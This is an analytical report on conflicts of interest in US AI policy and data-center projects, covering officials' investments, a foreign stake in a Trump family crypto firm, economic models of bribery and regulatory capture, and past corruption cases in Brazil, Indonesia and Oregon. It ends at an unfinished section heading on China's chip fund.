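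Under the AI waiver, Sacks was selling his stakes in large AI companies such as Meta, Amazon and xAI. The Times counted 449 AI-related investments that he kept, directly or through Craft. The White House had labeled 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House wrote in the waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI "in any material way" in their main business, but probably would later.

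The count of 449 may overstate the problem, because venture capital firms often hold small stakes in hundreds of start-ups, and by 2025 nearly every software company advertised some AI feature. The more serious problem is that the public filings omit the value of the stakes Sacks kept and the dates he sold the others. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether he sold before a favorable policy and missed a gain, or sold afterward and profited from it.

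Sacks says serving in government cost him a lot of money because he had to sell promising investments. The White House says he had sold or begun selling more than 99% of the holdings that could raise a concern. In *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison is fair in one respect, since a valid waiver permits what would otherwise be a crime. But Congress created waivers for this purpose, and many special government employees receive them.

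Shontell defends the arrangement by arguing that government needs people who understand the technology. Sacks told her that Washington's think tank experts "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works". This is a good reason to ask investors for advice, but a much weaker one for letting them run policy while they keep their investments, or for leaving the value of those investments out of the public record.

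A waiver also does little about income from sources other than shares. In July 2025 Sacks arranged for his podcast, *All-In*, to host an AI summit where Trump spoke. The podcast had asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for packages that included access to a private reception, according to a proposal the Times saw. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly insisted on a second host. Hoffman said the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the event.

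### The 130-day limit and Sacks's departure

The looser ethics rules for special government employees depend on their work being temporary. Any day with more than trivial government work counts toward the limit of 130 days in a 365-day period, wherever the person works. Sacks had said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington. Half of every five-day week comes to 130 days a year, so a substantive policy call from California on any other day would have put him over the limit.

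In September 2025, eight lawmakers, all Democrats or independents who caucus with them, asked Sacks how many days he had served. They calculated in their letter that he would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Craft said he was splitting his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work. That method is right if the count included every such day, but neither Craft nor the White House published a number. They could easily have settled the dispute by publishing a list of the dates, which would have revealed no trade secrets.

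Sacks left the post on March 26, 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, according to Reuters. An administration official told The Daily Signal that he had not served his 130 days consecutively. He had started 14 months earlier, but this doesn't prove that he exceeded the 130-day limit, because the limit applies to each 365-day period.

Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta. Members of such committees can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, which is an easier test to pass. By June he was stepping back from daily involvement, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reported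 that he still praised a change to a presidential order on AI that month.

### The Office of Government Ethics

Sacks also says the Office of Government Ethics approved his waivers and found no conflicts in his firm's investments. The office writes the federal ethics rules, reviews senior officials' disclosures and advises on waivers, but it can't prosecute anyone or veto a waiver. In the crypto waiver, the White House emphasized that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House.

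Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director, David Huitema, in February 2025, about a month before the first waiver. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, noted in a letter published by the committee (2025) that no president had done this before. The law gives the director a five-year term but no explicit protection from removal, so the dismissal was probably legal. By May, Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was also the office's acting director.

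Warren asked Greer when the White House had consulted the ethics office and what it had advised. Approval from an ethics office is less reassuring when the president has just dismissed its head and put a cabinet member in charge, especially if the office's advice stays private. Its career staff may well have reviewed the waivers carefully, however.

### Doug Burgum and data centers on public land

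Interior Secretary Doug Burgum leads the administration's effort to open public land to data centers. *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, a ProPublica investigation (Olalde, 2026), reports that he also has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies. He holds the stakes through Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded.

The estimate came from Save Our Parks, a public lands advocacy group, not from ProPublica. The group identified AI companies by their marketing materials, so it probably counted some firms that mention AI mainly to attract customers. The top of the range is more than three times the bottom because the disclosure form uses wide value categories. Still, the list of holdings comes from Burgum's own disclosure, and even the lowest figure is a lot of money.

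The Interior Department replied that Burgum "has met his federal ethics and financial disclosure obligations" and called any suggestion that his investments drive his decisions "false and completely unsupported", according to Bot Mutiny's *Interior Secretary Burgum Holds Millions in AI Investments While Pushing Data Centers* (2026), a summary of the ProPublica report.

Burgum seems to be on fairly safe legal ground. In his ethics agreement, he promised to resign from his positions at Arthur Ventures but not to give up his financial interests there. At his confirmation hearing, he said he knew of no holdings that could create a conflict or the appearance of one, according to Public Domain's *PUBLIC RECORDS*. He has since reported purchases in two Arthur Ventures funds (Burgum, 2025, *Periodic Transaction Report*; Burgum, 2026, *Periodic Transaction Report*), and ethics officials certified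 both reports. The purchases may fulfill earlier commitments, since venture funds often collect money years after investors promise it.

Ethics experts told ProPublica that the investments appear acceptable under the criminal law, which sets a high burden of proof. The likely reason is that a start-up selling AI software gains only indirectly when a different company builds a data center in Nevada. The gain would be more direct if Arthur Ventures owned part of the developer.

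The rules on appearances are harder to satisfy. Cynthia Brown, a lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, said these rules should keep Burgum from promoting data centers on federal land while he holds AI investments. Richard Painter, who was chief ethics lawyer to President George W. Bush, said the answer in that administration would have been "he has to recuse". Recusal would bar Burgum from data center work, which has become a large part of his job. Selling the stakes would solve the problem and let him continue that work, though private fund shares can be slow to sell and may bring a low price.

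The department's decisions could be worth a great deal to developers. Its Bureau of Land Management was reviewing applications for about 15 data centers in six western states. In June it approved one near Boulder City, Nevada, by changing a solar plant's permit, without studying the environmental effects. An Interior appeals board later paused the project and sent it back for review. Burgum met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025, according to schedules compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen. An Interior secretary would meet such companies anyway, so the meetings are weak evidence of favoritism.

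Two less prominent officials may have more direct conflicts. Steve Pearce, the Bureau's director, kept an investment in Titan Development, a real estate company that has managed land purchases for data centers. Michael Boren, who oversees the Forest Service, reported a stake of up to $500,000 in Valar Atomics, which wants to build a data center complex on Bureau land in Utah. Pearce runs the agency that decides on that project, while Boren works in a different department and may have no say over it. Spokespeople for both men's agencies told ProPublica that they comply with all ethics requirements.

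### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

The third case involves the president's family. In September 2024, Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a crypto company. Its co-founders included Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, a staff report that draws heavily on press investigations, describes how a company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan bought 49% of the business. The sheikh, who is the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, an Emirati AI company that wanted American chips, and controls MGX, one of the first investors in Stargate.

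| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | The sheikh's company agrees to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty, four days before Trump's inauguration |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use its stablecoin for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance |
| May 13, 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinds a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports |
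| May 14, 2025 | The US and the UAE reach a preliminary agreement on chips and a data center campus |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commerce Department authorizes the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 |
| January 31, 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* reveals the 49% stake |
| February 11, 2026 | House Democrats ask for an investigation |

About $187 million of the first payment reportedly went to Trump family entities and $31 million to Witkoff family entities. Two G42 executives joined World Liberty's five-member board. The May agreement would let the UAE import about 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. It also included plans for a five-gigawatt campus, with roughly four times the power of Colossus 2. US intelligence officials had worried for years that G42 might pass American technology to China.

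The Senate Democrats list ten policy decisions that helped the UAE and write that these "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. That wording is suitably cautious, but the list is one-sided. It omits anything the UAE asked for and didn't get, and some of the decisions helped many countries. For example, ending the Biden-era rule removed limits on most of the world.

World Liberty has denied any connection between the investment and the chips, and has said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the deal. Trump told reporters that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handle the business. The White House has said that he acts only in the public's interest.

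The chip agreement has other plausible explanations. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued in White House meetings that the US would beat China by selling its technology around the world. When the Commerce Department authorized the chips for G42, it also authorized up to 35,000 for Humain, a Saudi company with no known stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump family also has business ties to Saudi Arabia, but the Humain authorization suggests the administration might well have sold chips to the Gulf even without the investment.

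Even so, this is the most serious of the three cases. The sums are much larger than any known gain to Sacks or Burgum from a single decision, and the buyer was a senior foreign official with a direct interest in US policy. Yet the conflict-of-interest law gives prosecutors little basis for a case. It covers Witkoff but not Trump, and it doesn't count an adult child's shares as the parent's own. Whether Witkoff violated it would depend on what he himself still owned and what part he played in the chip talks.

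### Finding out whether an interest changed a decision

Records like these can prove that an official had an interest and that a payment came before a decision, but not that the official would have decided differently without either. Sacks might have favored chip exports even if he had no investments, and Burgum supported energy development long before the current data center boom.

An investigator would have to look at how officials made the decision. House Oversight Democrats (2026) sent the Commerce Department's acting inspector general eight questions about the chip approvals, including who first proposed the licenses, whether career experts assessed the risks, who objected, and whether the departments of State, Defense and Energy saw the applications in time. Proof that officials skipped steps for G42 that they followed for similar buyers would be much stronger evidence than the timeline.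 Memos written before January 2025 could also show whether the policy was already under way.

An independent valuation of World Liberty would also help. The sheikh's company bought 49% for $500 million, which values the whole business at about $1 billion. The purchase could have been an ordinary investment if that price was fair, but if it was far too high, the buyer probably wanted something besides the shares. Even an inflated price wouldn't prove that anyone in Washington gave the buyer what it wanted, or that Trump knew what that was.

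Preventing a conflict is usually easier than proving years later that it did harm. The White House could publish waivers on the day it signs them, with dollar values, sale dates and a running count of days served. Congress could require the president to disclose within 30 days any foreign official who buys a large share of a family business. Under such a rule, lawmakers would have known about the World Liberty stake by mid-February 2025, three months before the chip agreement instead of eight months after it.

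## What economic theory predicts about corruption and capture

Economic models can predict which deals tempt officials and companies most, which is useful because auditors can't examine everything. Like financial disclosures, the models can't prove that a private interest changed any one official's decision.

### When an official refuses a bribe

The standard model of bribery goes back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). It assumes that officials compare a bribe with what they would lose if someone caught them. In the simple version that Olken teaches in *Corruption Lecture*, an official earns a wage *w*, could earn *v* in another job, and has the chance to take a bribe *b*. With probability *p*, someone detects the bribe, and the official loses both the bribe and the job. Otherwise the official keeps the bribe and the wage. The official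 refuses if

*w* − *v* > *b* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

An official who approves data center leases might earn $50,000 a year more than in another job and have ten years left until retirement, so keeping the job is worth $500,000. If the official would also give up $2 million to avoid prison, the total loss from being caught is $2.5 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the risk of that loss outweighs a 90% chance of keeping the bribe only if the bribe is below about $278,000. A company building a $44 billion data center could offer $1 million, which is about 0.002% of the project's cost.

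Higher pay doesn't help much. Doubling the pay advantage to $100,000 a year raises the cutoff only from $278,000 to $333,000. Tripling the chance of detection to 30% instead raises it to almost $1.1 million. Many officials would refuse any bribe because they think it is wrong, so these numbers apply only to those who would consider one.

The chance of detection may depend on how many officials are honest, since only honest colleagues report bribes. Olken shows that an agency can then settle into either of two stable states. If the loss from getting caught equals the bribe, and the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest, honesty pays as long as more than half of them are honest. Below that, corruption pays and spreads. Even a short crackdown or a short lapse in oversight could therefore have lasting effects. This is one reason to worry about the vacant inspector general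 posts even if a later president fills them.

For AI data centers, the model predicts that bribery will be most common where a lot of money is at stake and outsiders can see very little. Export licenses and share purchases fit that description better than competitive purchases do. The prediction assumes that the risk of detection deters officials in practice, which field experiments with audits have tested.

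### Why a regulator might keep quiet

Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company with billions of dollars at stake will work much harder to influence a rule than a voter who stands to lose a few dollars. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

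People still disagree about what "capture" covers. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), defines it broadly as special interests' influence on "state intervention in any of its forms", and more narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad definition would include much ordinary lobbying.

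Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) examines how capture could work inside an agency. A legislature relies on a regulator who knows more than it does about the industry, and the industry can reward the regulator for hiding some of that knowledge.

The following example uses the economic model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021). A fictional company, Northlight, expects to earn $2 billion from a new AI model. There is a 10% chance that the AI model is unsafe, in which case it would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a legislature that knows nothing more should allow the release. Then a government tester finds proof that the AI model is unsafe. The tester can't fake such proof but can hide it. The tester's silence is worth up to $2 billion to Northlight and would cost society a net $8 billion.

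The legislature could pay testers a bonus for reporting problems, but the bonus would have to compete with Northlight's offer. Laffont and Tirole conclude that governments will instead tend to reduce how much an interest group can gain or lose from the regulator's decision. For AI models, this might mean releasing them in stages, so that no single test result is worth billions of dollars.

De Chiara and Schwarz argue that a well-paid future job can work better than a bribe. Testers can see whom Northlight hires, but they can't check whether it paid the last tester who cooperated, because bribes have to stay secret. If lenient testers keep getting good jobs at Northlight, the next tester can infer that leniency is rewarded without any conversation that a prosecutor could use as evidence. Northlight can also say, often truthfully, that it hired the person for their expertise. The scheme works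 only if Northlight expects to deal with the agency for years, because otherwise it has no reason to keep its unspoken promise.

A complete ban on such jobs would stop this, but it would also keep useful expertise out of companies and make it harder to recruit testers. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, under which testers may join the company only if they reported a problem with its product. But if Northlight can influence how safe its product is, it might spend less on safety so that testers find more problems and it can hire more of them.

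Officials seem to think about these jobs in advance. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that US federal salaries bunch just below the level that triggers limits on later employment. Studies of how former officials behaved while in government have found more mixed results.

Economic theory predicts that officials who could later work for the companies that own or use AI data centers will report fewer problems, especially where nobody outside the agency can repeat the tests.

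It is unclear how common capture is. Dal Bó called the evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, thought this was still broadly correct, though becoming less so. They also warn against assuming that whoever gains from a rule must have captured the regulator. For example, every major interest group, including listeners, supported the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to expand the broadcast spectrum. Historians often blamed incumbent broadcasters for the decision, but there is no evidence that the broadcasters applied improper pressure.

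Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms have most of the resources. He concludes that legislatures should mostly rely on general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence, instead of writing rules for AI. His diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't justify his conclusion on its own. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no rule. If a testing rule would prevent $10 billion of harm at a cost of $3 billion, and lobbying reduces its benefits by $4 billion, the public still gains $3 billion by keeping it. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is quite rare.

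### Bidding low and renegotiating

A company can also win a contract openly and exploit the government afterward. Suppose any competent company could build a particular data center for $10 billion. An honest bidder asks for $10.5 billion, but Northlight wins by bidding $9 billion, which is $1 billion below cost. Halfway through construction, Northlight announces that the cooling system will cost more than expected and asks for another $2 billion. Replacing Northlight at that point would cost $3 billion in delays and redesign, so the government pays. Northlight collects $11 billion, making a $1 billion profit, and the government has paid $500 million more than the honest bid.

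This strategy can work only if the contract can't cover every possible change and the government can't convincingly promise to refuse. Even then, Northlight makes money on average only if its chance of getting the extra $2 billion is above 50%.

If all the bidders expect the same $2 billion increase, competition may push their opening bids down to $8.5 billion, and the final price will still be $10.5 billion. Taxpayers lose much more when one bidder is unusually good at renegotiating. Suppose Northlight's costs are $11 billion, but it has friends in government who will approve the extra money. It can bid $9.5 billion, beat the honest company and collect $11.5 billion after the increase. The government has chosen a worse builder and paid $1 billion more for it. A company might also bribe officials to approve the increase. Contract changes were central to the scandal around the Brazilian builder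 Odebrecht.

Economic theory predicts that AI data center suppliers will make their big price increases after the government can no longer switch suppliers cheaply. A company's wish to win future contracts should restrain it, but not by much if the government has only three or four companies to choose from. Contract design probably matters more. The payment terms and price cap in the EU's gigafactory tender remove much of the opportunity to raise prices, and India can rent chips from another supplier.

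### Expecting a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, which often kept losing money because their managers expected the state to cover the losses. He called this a "soft budget constraint". The same expectation can change how a private company invests.

Suppose Northlight can build a modest data center for customers who have already signed up, and earn a guaranteed $1 billion. Or it can build a huge one and hope that customers arrive, with equal chances of gaining or losing $6 billion. The huge project is worth nothing on average, so Northlight should build the modest one. But if it is sure the government would bail it out by covering any loss, the huge project is worth $3 billion to it on average. It will prefer the huge project if it thinks the chance of a bailout is better than one in three.

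Governments find it hard to rule out a rescue because paying can be the sensible choice once a project is under way. A data center that costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth only $5 billion was a bad investment. But if the company runs out of money after spending $7 billion, the government can spend the remaining $3 billion to finish a data center worth $5 billion. Officials may also want to protect jobs or avoid embarrassment. Companies know in advance that governments have these reasons to rescue them.

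A formal loan guarantee creates the same temptation, but the Federal Credit Reform Act requires the agency to budget for expected losses, which nobody does for a rescue the government never promised. Private guarantees are less worrying for taxpayers. If Nvidia covers SB Energy's losses at Portsmouth, as reported, Nvidia's shareholders would pay, so they would have good reason to watch the project closely.

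If this model applies to AI data centers, lenders will charge government-backed companies less interest even on debt that the government hasn't guaranteed, and those companies will build further ahead of demand. Lower interest rates alone would be weak evidence for the model, since government backing can also make a project safer, for example by securing its power supply. The evidence would be stronger if the projects were also riskier.

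### Whether planners lie about costs

The best-known baseline for predicting cost overruns comes from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the final construction costs of 258 projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion, with the estimates made when the decision to build was taken, adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. The average overrun across all projects was 28%, with averages of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

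Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained the low estimates. If the errors were honest, they argued, about as many estimates would be too high as too low, and forecasters would improve with practice. But they found no improvement over 70 years. Optimism could hardly explain a whole profession making the same mistake for decades. Promoters have an obvious reason to make a project look cheap, since that helps it win approval. The most direct evidence comes from earlier interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists admitted that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But Wachs studied only a small number of projects, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they haven't provided final proof.

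Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that a pattern like this can appear even if every forecast is unbiased. Suppose ten proposed projects would each cost $10 billion. Honest forecasters make mistakes in both directions, so they estimate $8 billion for five of them and $12 billion for the other five. If the government builds only the five with the lower estimates, all five cost 25% more than forecast, even though the ten forecasts were right on average. The forecasts that were too high never enter the data because nobody builds those projects.

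This is a serious problem for the argument that honest errors should balance out. It also weakens the argument about learning, because selection keeps producing overruns as long as forecasts are imprecise. Eliasson and Fosgerau give examples in which the effect may be substantial, but these don't prove that it accounts for the whole 28%. Selection also can't explain what the planners told Wachs. Lying and selection probably both contribute, and we can't tell from overruns alone how much is due to each.

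Other critics reject the data as well as the interpretation. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the case for systematic optimism rests on "methodological artifacts". In an earlier exchange, Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, had accused two of these critics of bad practice, such as mixing inconsistent baselines and using data without the outliers. The choice of baseline matters because estimates get more accurate as a design develops. An overrun will usually be smaller when measured against the estimate at contract signing than against the estimate at the political decision. The earlier estimate is the better test of whether officials had good information when they chose to build.

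The 28% overrun for transport projects, which would be about $12 billion on a $44 billion data center, doesn't directly apply to data centers. More than two-thirds of a data center's cost is computing hardware, which has a market price and doesn't depend on ground conditions, so cost estimates may be more accurate for data centers than for tunnels. Promoters' forecasts of jobs and customer demand are harder to check, so they may deserve more suspicion than the construction budget.

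### Evidence that could refute the predictions

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Bribery is most common where outsiders see least | Random audits find just as much of it in competitive purchases as in share deals and export licenses |
| Officials who could join AI companies report fewer problems with them | Independent retests show that these officials miss no more problems than colleagues who can't take such jobs |
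| Price increases follow once switching becomes expensive | Increases are just as large where another supplier could easily take over |
| Backed companies borrow more cheaply and take more risk | Their interest rates and building plans match those of similar companies without backing |
| Promoters understate costs on purpose | Independent estimators with nothing to gain make equally low estimates for the same projects |

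Counting prosecutions wouldn't test the prediction about bribery, because the places where bribes are hardest to detect would also produce the fewest cases. Governments could make a much better test of the prediction about costs possible by keeping every bidder's original estimate, including those for projects they reject. Without the rejected estimates, nobody can tell whether a winning estimate was dishonest or honest but too low by chance.

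## What court cases, inquiries and audits of past projects found

Most of the best-documented scandals in public works and industrial policy involved projects that had safeguards, such as competitive tenders or independent directors. Insiders got around these safeguards, and the authorities usually found out years later. The American bank rescue of 2008 is a partial exception, because a new watchdog stopped one large fraud before any money was paid out.

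### Odebrecht's bribery department

Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, had an excellent reputation. In 2010 the Swiss business school IMD named it the world's best family business, partly for its social responsibility, according to Conversable Economist's *Odebrecht the largest foreign bribery case in history* (2021).

By then Odebrecht had a department for paying bribes, the Division of Structured Operations. The finance department and some subsidiaries first moved money off the company's books. The division tracked it in a "shadow" budget on a separate computer system, where staff used codenames and passwords, Global Construction Review reported. The division then sent the money through layers of offshore companies to officials and political parties. The US Department of Justice's *Odebrecht and Braskem plead guilty* puts the bribes at about $788 million and traces the scheme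 to the highest levels of the company, so internal auditors had little chance of stopping it. About 600 officials in 12 countries took bribes, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *What the Odebrecht Case Teaches* (2021).

In 2014 Brazilian police investigating money laundering found corruption at Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, which led them to Odebrecht's bribery scheme. A secretary in the company's bribery department later helped investigators understand its records. In December 2016 Odebrecht pleaded guilty in a US court and agreed to pay between $2.6 billion and $4.5 billion, Construction Management reported. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Odebrecht and Braskem to Plead Guilty to Bribery* puts the corrupt payments and profits at $3.3 billion, which is more than the low end of that range. In 2023 a Brazilian Supreme Court justice threw out evidence from the company's settlement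 in Brazil. The ruling has helped many of the accused there, but the US plea stands.

*The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel and colleagues, 2021) explains that Odebrecht paid bribes to shape the terms of tenders in its favor and to get better terms in renegotiations. It found that costs rose by an average of 70.8% on projects where the company paid bribes and by 5.6% on projects where it didn't.

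The bribes may not have caused the whole difference. Odebrecht may have paid them mostly on large or complicated projects, where costs rise more anyway, or in countries where officials could easily approve changes. But if Odebrecht hid some bribes from investigators, a few of the apparently clean projects were corrupt too, and the real difference could be larger.

Campos and colleagues also found that the bribes, and the profits from bribing, came to only one or two percent of a project's cost, far less than the 70.8% increase. This is probably because the opening bid in the renegotiation model is low, so much of the increase just brings the price back up to what the work costs.

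Auditors can find the contract increase much more easily than the bribe. A $15 million payment through offshore companies may leave no trace in the government's accounts, but someone in the government has to approve an extra $708 million. Publishing each large contract change, with the reasons for it and an outside cost estimate, would make it harder to obtain that approval with a bribe.

### Indonesia's temporary national data center

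In 2020 Indonesia's communications ministry began paying companies to provide temporary data centers for government agencies while it built a permanent one. These centers stored ordinary government data and did not train AI models. They cost about Rp 958 billion ($58.5 million) over five years, far less than AI data centers typically cost. But like a government backing an AI data center, the ministry had to choose a technical supplier it would then depend on.

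In March 2026 the Jakarta Corruption Court found that officials had rigged the tenders in favor of Lintasarta, a subsidiary of the telecom group Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. According to The Star's *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case*, they removed requirements that Lintasarta couldn't meet. The company then put Rp 40 billion ($2.4 million) of hardware and software into the project. In 2020 the officials threatened that it would lose the next year's contract unless it paid Rp 3 billion (about $180,000).

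This reverses the usual renegotiation problem, since officials exploited a supplier that had already invested and couldn't afford to leave. A longer contract with fixed renewal conditions would have given them less to threaten Lintasarta with, but it would also have locked in a company that shouldn't have won.

Lintasarta kept winning contracts, whose value grew from Rp 60 billion in 2020 to more than Rp 188 billion in 2022, according to prosecutors' figures in *Graft allegations in National Data Center linked to 2024 ransomware attack* (Isaac, 2025). The court accepted state auditors' estimate that the corruption cost the public Rp 140.8 billion ($8.3 million), or roughly 40% of the contracts' value for those three years. Prosecutors had first put the loss at about Rp 500 billion, so early estimates in such cases deserve some caution.

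The court sentenced Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, a former director general at the ministry, to six years in prison and ordered him to repay Rp 6.5 billion. Another former official, Bambang Dwi Anggono, reportedly got nine years. The same news reports say that prosecutors had asked for seven and that the sentences were lighter than requested, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The court also jailed a procurement officer and two company managers. All five said they would consider whether to appeal.

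Prosecutors looked into the tenders only because of a cyberattack. In June 2024, hackers attacked the temporary center in Surabaya with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The temporary centers held data from more than 400 agencies, and the attack disrupted immigration and other public services. In March 2025, prosecutors said they suspected corruption had caused the attack.

The judges found that the winning company did not meet international standards for building and managing data centers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ex-communications ministry officials jailed in data center graft case* (2026). News accounts of the verdict do not mention any finding that this let the hackers in.

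There are good reasons to keep the two claims apart. The standard that prosecutors cited, ISO 22301, covers keeping services running during a disruption, so a supplier that met it might have recovered faster but would not necessarily have kept the hackers out. The Jakarta Post's *Top communications ministry official resigns following ransomware attack* (2024) reports that the attacked center rented only its network from Lintasarta and rented its infrastructure from a different company, Telkomsigma. Officials told parliament after the attack that almost none of the data there had a backup, which could explain much of the damage whether or not anyone took bribes.

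### Morrow County's fiber company

In Morrow County, Oregon, local officials voted on Amazon's tax relief while they part-owned a company that sold services to Amazon. The county has about 13,000 residents and several large Amazon data centers. Local bodies gave Amazon $245 million of property tax relief between 2018 and mid-2024, according to Bend Bulletin's *Former Oregon officials will pay $2,000 each to settle ethics complaint* (2024). Port commissioners Jerry Healy and Marvin Padberg and county commissioner Don Russell voted for the relief, and each owned 20% of Windwave, which provided Amazon's fiber-optic connections.

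Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, a Democrat, is suing over how they got those shares. The state's complaint, Oregon Department of Justice's *State v. Healy, et al* (2025), alleges the following steps:

1. Windwave belonged to Inland, a nonprofit that provided internet service to rural schools, hospitals and courthouses. The three officials, the port's general manager and Windwave's chief executive sat on the boards of one or both, and decided to buy Windwave for themselves.
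2. In 2017 they hired a valuation firm but gave it financial records only up to March of that year. The firm valued Windwave at $1.9 million, and later at $2.6 million because of a change in tax law.
3. Three of the buyers left Inland's board, and directors with no stake in the purchase took their places so that they could approve it. These directors had long-standing ties to the buyers and did no analysis of their own.
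4. The buyers ignored repeated advice from Inland's lawyers to get an updated valuation and a "fairness opinion", which is an expert's view on whether a deal is fair to the seller. Meanwhile, Healy wrote to the other buyers that delay had "already cost us 2017 net profits of $1,500,000".
5. In May 2018 they bought Windwave for $2.6 million, when it was worth at least $9.5 million. Inland lent $734,000 toward the deal at a below-market interest rate.

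The state also alleges that the buyers knew from the port's confidential talks with Amazon that more data centers were coming. Attorney General Rayfield called the purchase "a betrayal of trust" in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Sues Public Officials and Community Leaders* (2025).

The defendants deny wrongdoing. Their lawyers argue that the buyers wanted to keep Windwave in local hands, that everyone knew about the data center boom, and that the state approved the sale in 2018 and sued too late (Sierra, 2026, *Oregon AG lawsuit over Morrow County broadband deal moves forward*). Greg Smith, a Republican state representative who was one of the replacement directors, writes in *Rep. Greg Smith comments on state lawsuit against Inland Development Corporation* (2025) that he owned no Windwave shares and never received money from the company. He says he relied on the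 professional valuation and on a letter in which the attorney general at the time "had no objection" to the sale.

The letter is the defendants' best argument, since an outside reviewer examined the sale and allowed it. The state answers that it had incomplete information. *Oregon Data Center Defendants Admit They Withheld Amazon Ties From State*, a local report by Francke that relays *The Oregonian*'s coverage, says the defendants have acknowledged leaving the name of Windwave's largest customer out of the papers they gave the state because of a nondisclosure agreement. If so, the papers omitted the fact that mattered most for the price, though the state could still have asked who the customer was.

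In March 2026 a judge let the lawsuit go ahead but told the state to make its allegations more specific. The case was still pending in August, according to *Oregon ethics commission fines Rep. Greg Smith $12K* (Nanguneri, 2026). The state is seeking $6.9 million in damages or an order undoing the sale.

The votes on tax relief led to a separate ethics case. Oregon requires officials to disclose a conflict of interest but lets them vote if the conflict is only "potential". State investigators found that the three did not always disclose their interest. In 2024 they agreed to pay $2,000 each, but denied wrongdoing and complained that the ethics commission's guidance had been inconsistent.

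Amazon paid Windwave more than $100 million from 2019 through 2022, according to Oregon Today News' *Amazon paid Oregon officials' company more than $100M* (2026). A 20% owner's share of that revenue would be over $20 million, though the profit was presumably much smaller. A $2,000 penalty is very unlikely to deter anyone with that much at stake. Even the commission's largest fines have been small, such as the $50,000 it imposed on a former governor's fiancée in 2018.

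Disclosure didn't help much either. In May 2023, while the state was already investigating, the port's five commissioners unanimously gave final approval to about $1 billion more in tax relief for five new data centers. Fortune (2023) reported that officials with an interest in Windwave said they had only a potential conflict over four of the five centers. A stronger rule would have required anyone whose company sells to the applicant to recuse themselves. A county this small might then struggle to find enough officials to vote, in which case a state body could decide instead.

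Two Morrow County commissioners who raised questions about the officials' dealings lost a recall election, and the state didn't investigate until a 2022 article in *The Oregonian* prompted it to, according to GovTech's *Oregon County Grapples With Aftermath of Data Center Dispute*. Voters in Columbiana, Alabama, did remove a mayor who had signed a secrecy agreement, but elections can't be the main safeguard when they can also remove the officials asking questions, as in Morrow County.

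None of this proves that the tax relief was a bad deal. Amazon is the county's largest taxpayer, and its data centers provided a third of property tax revenue in 2021. The state has not accused Amazon of anything. The company says it acted appropriately, but has declined to say whether it knew it was negotiating with part-owners of its fiber supplier.

### China's chip fund

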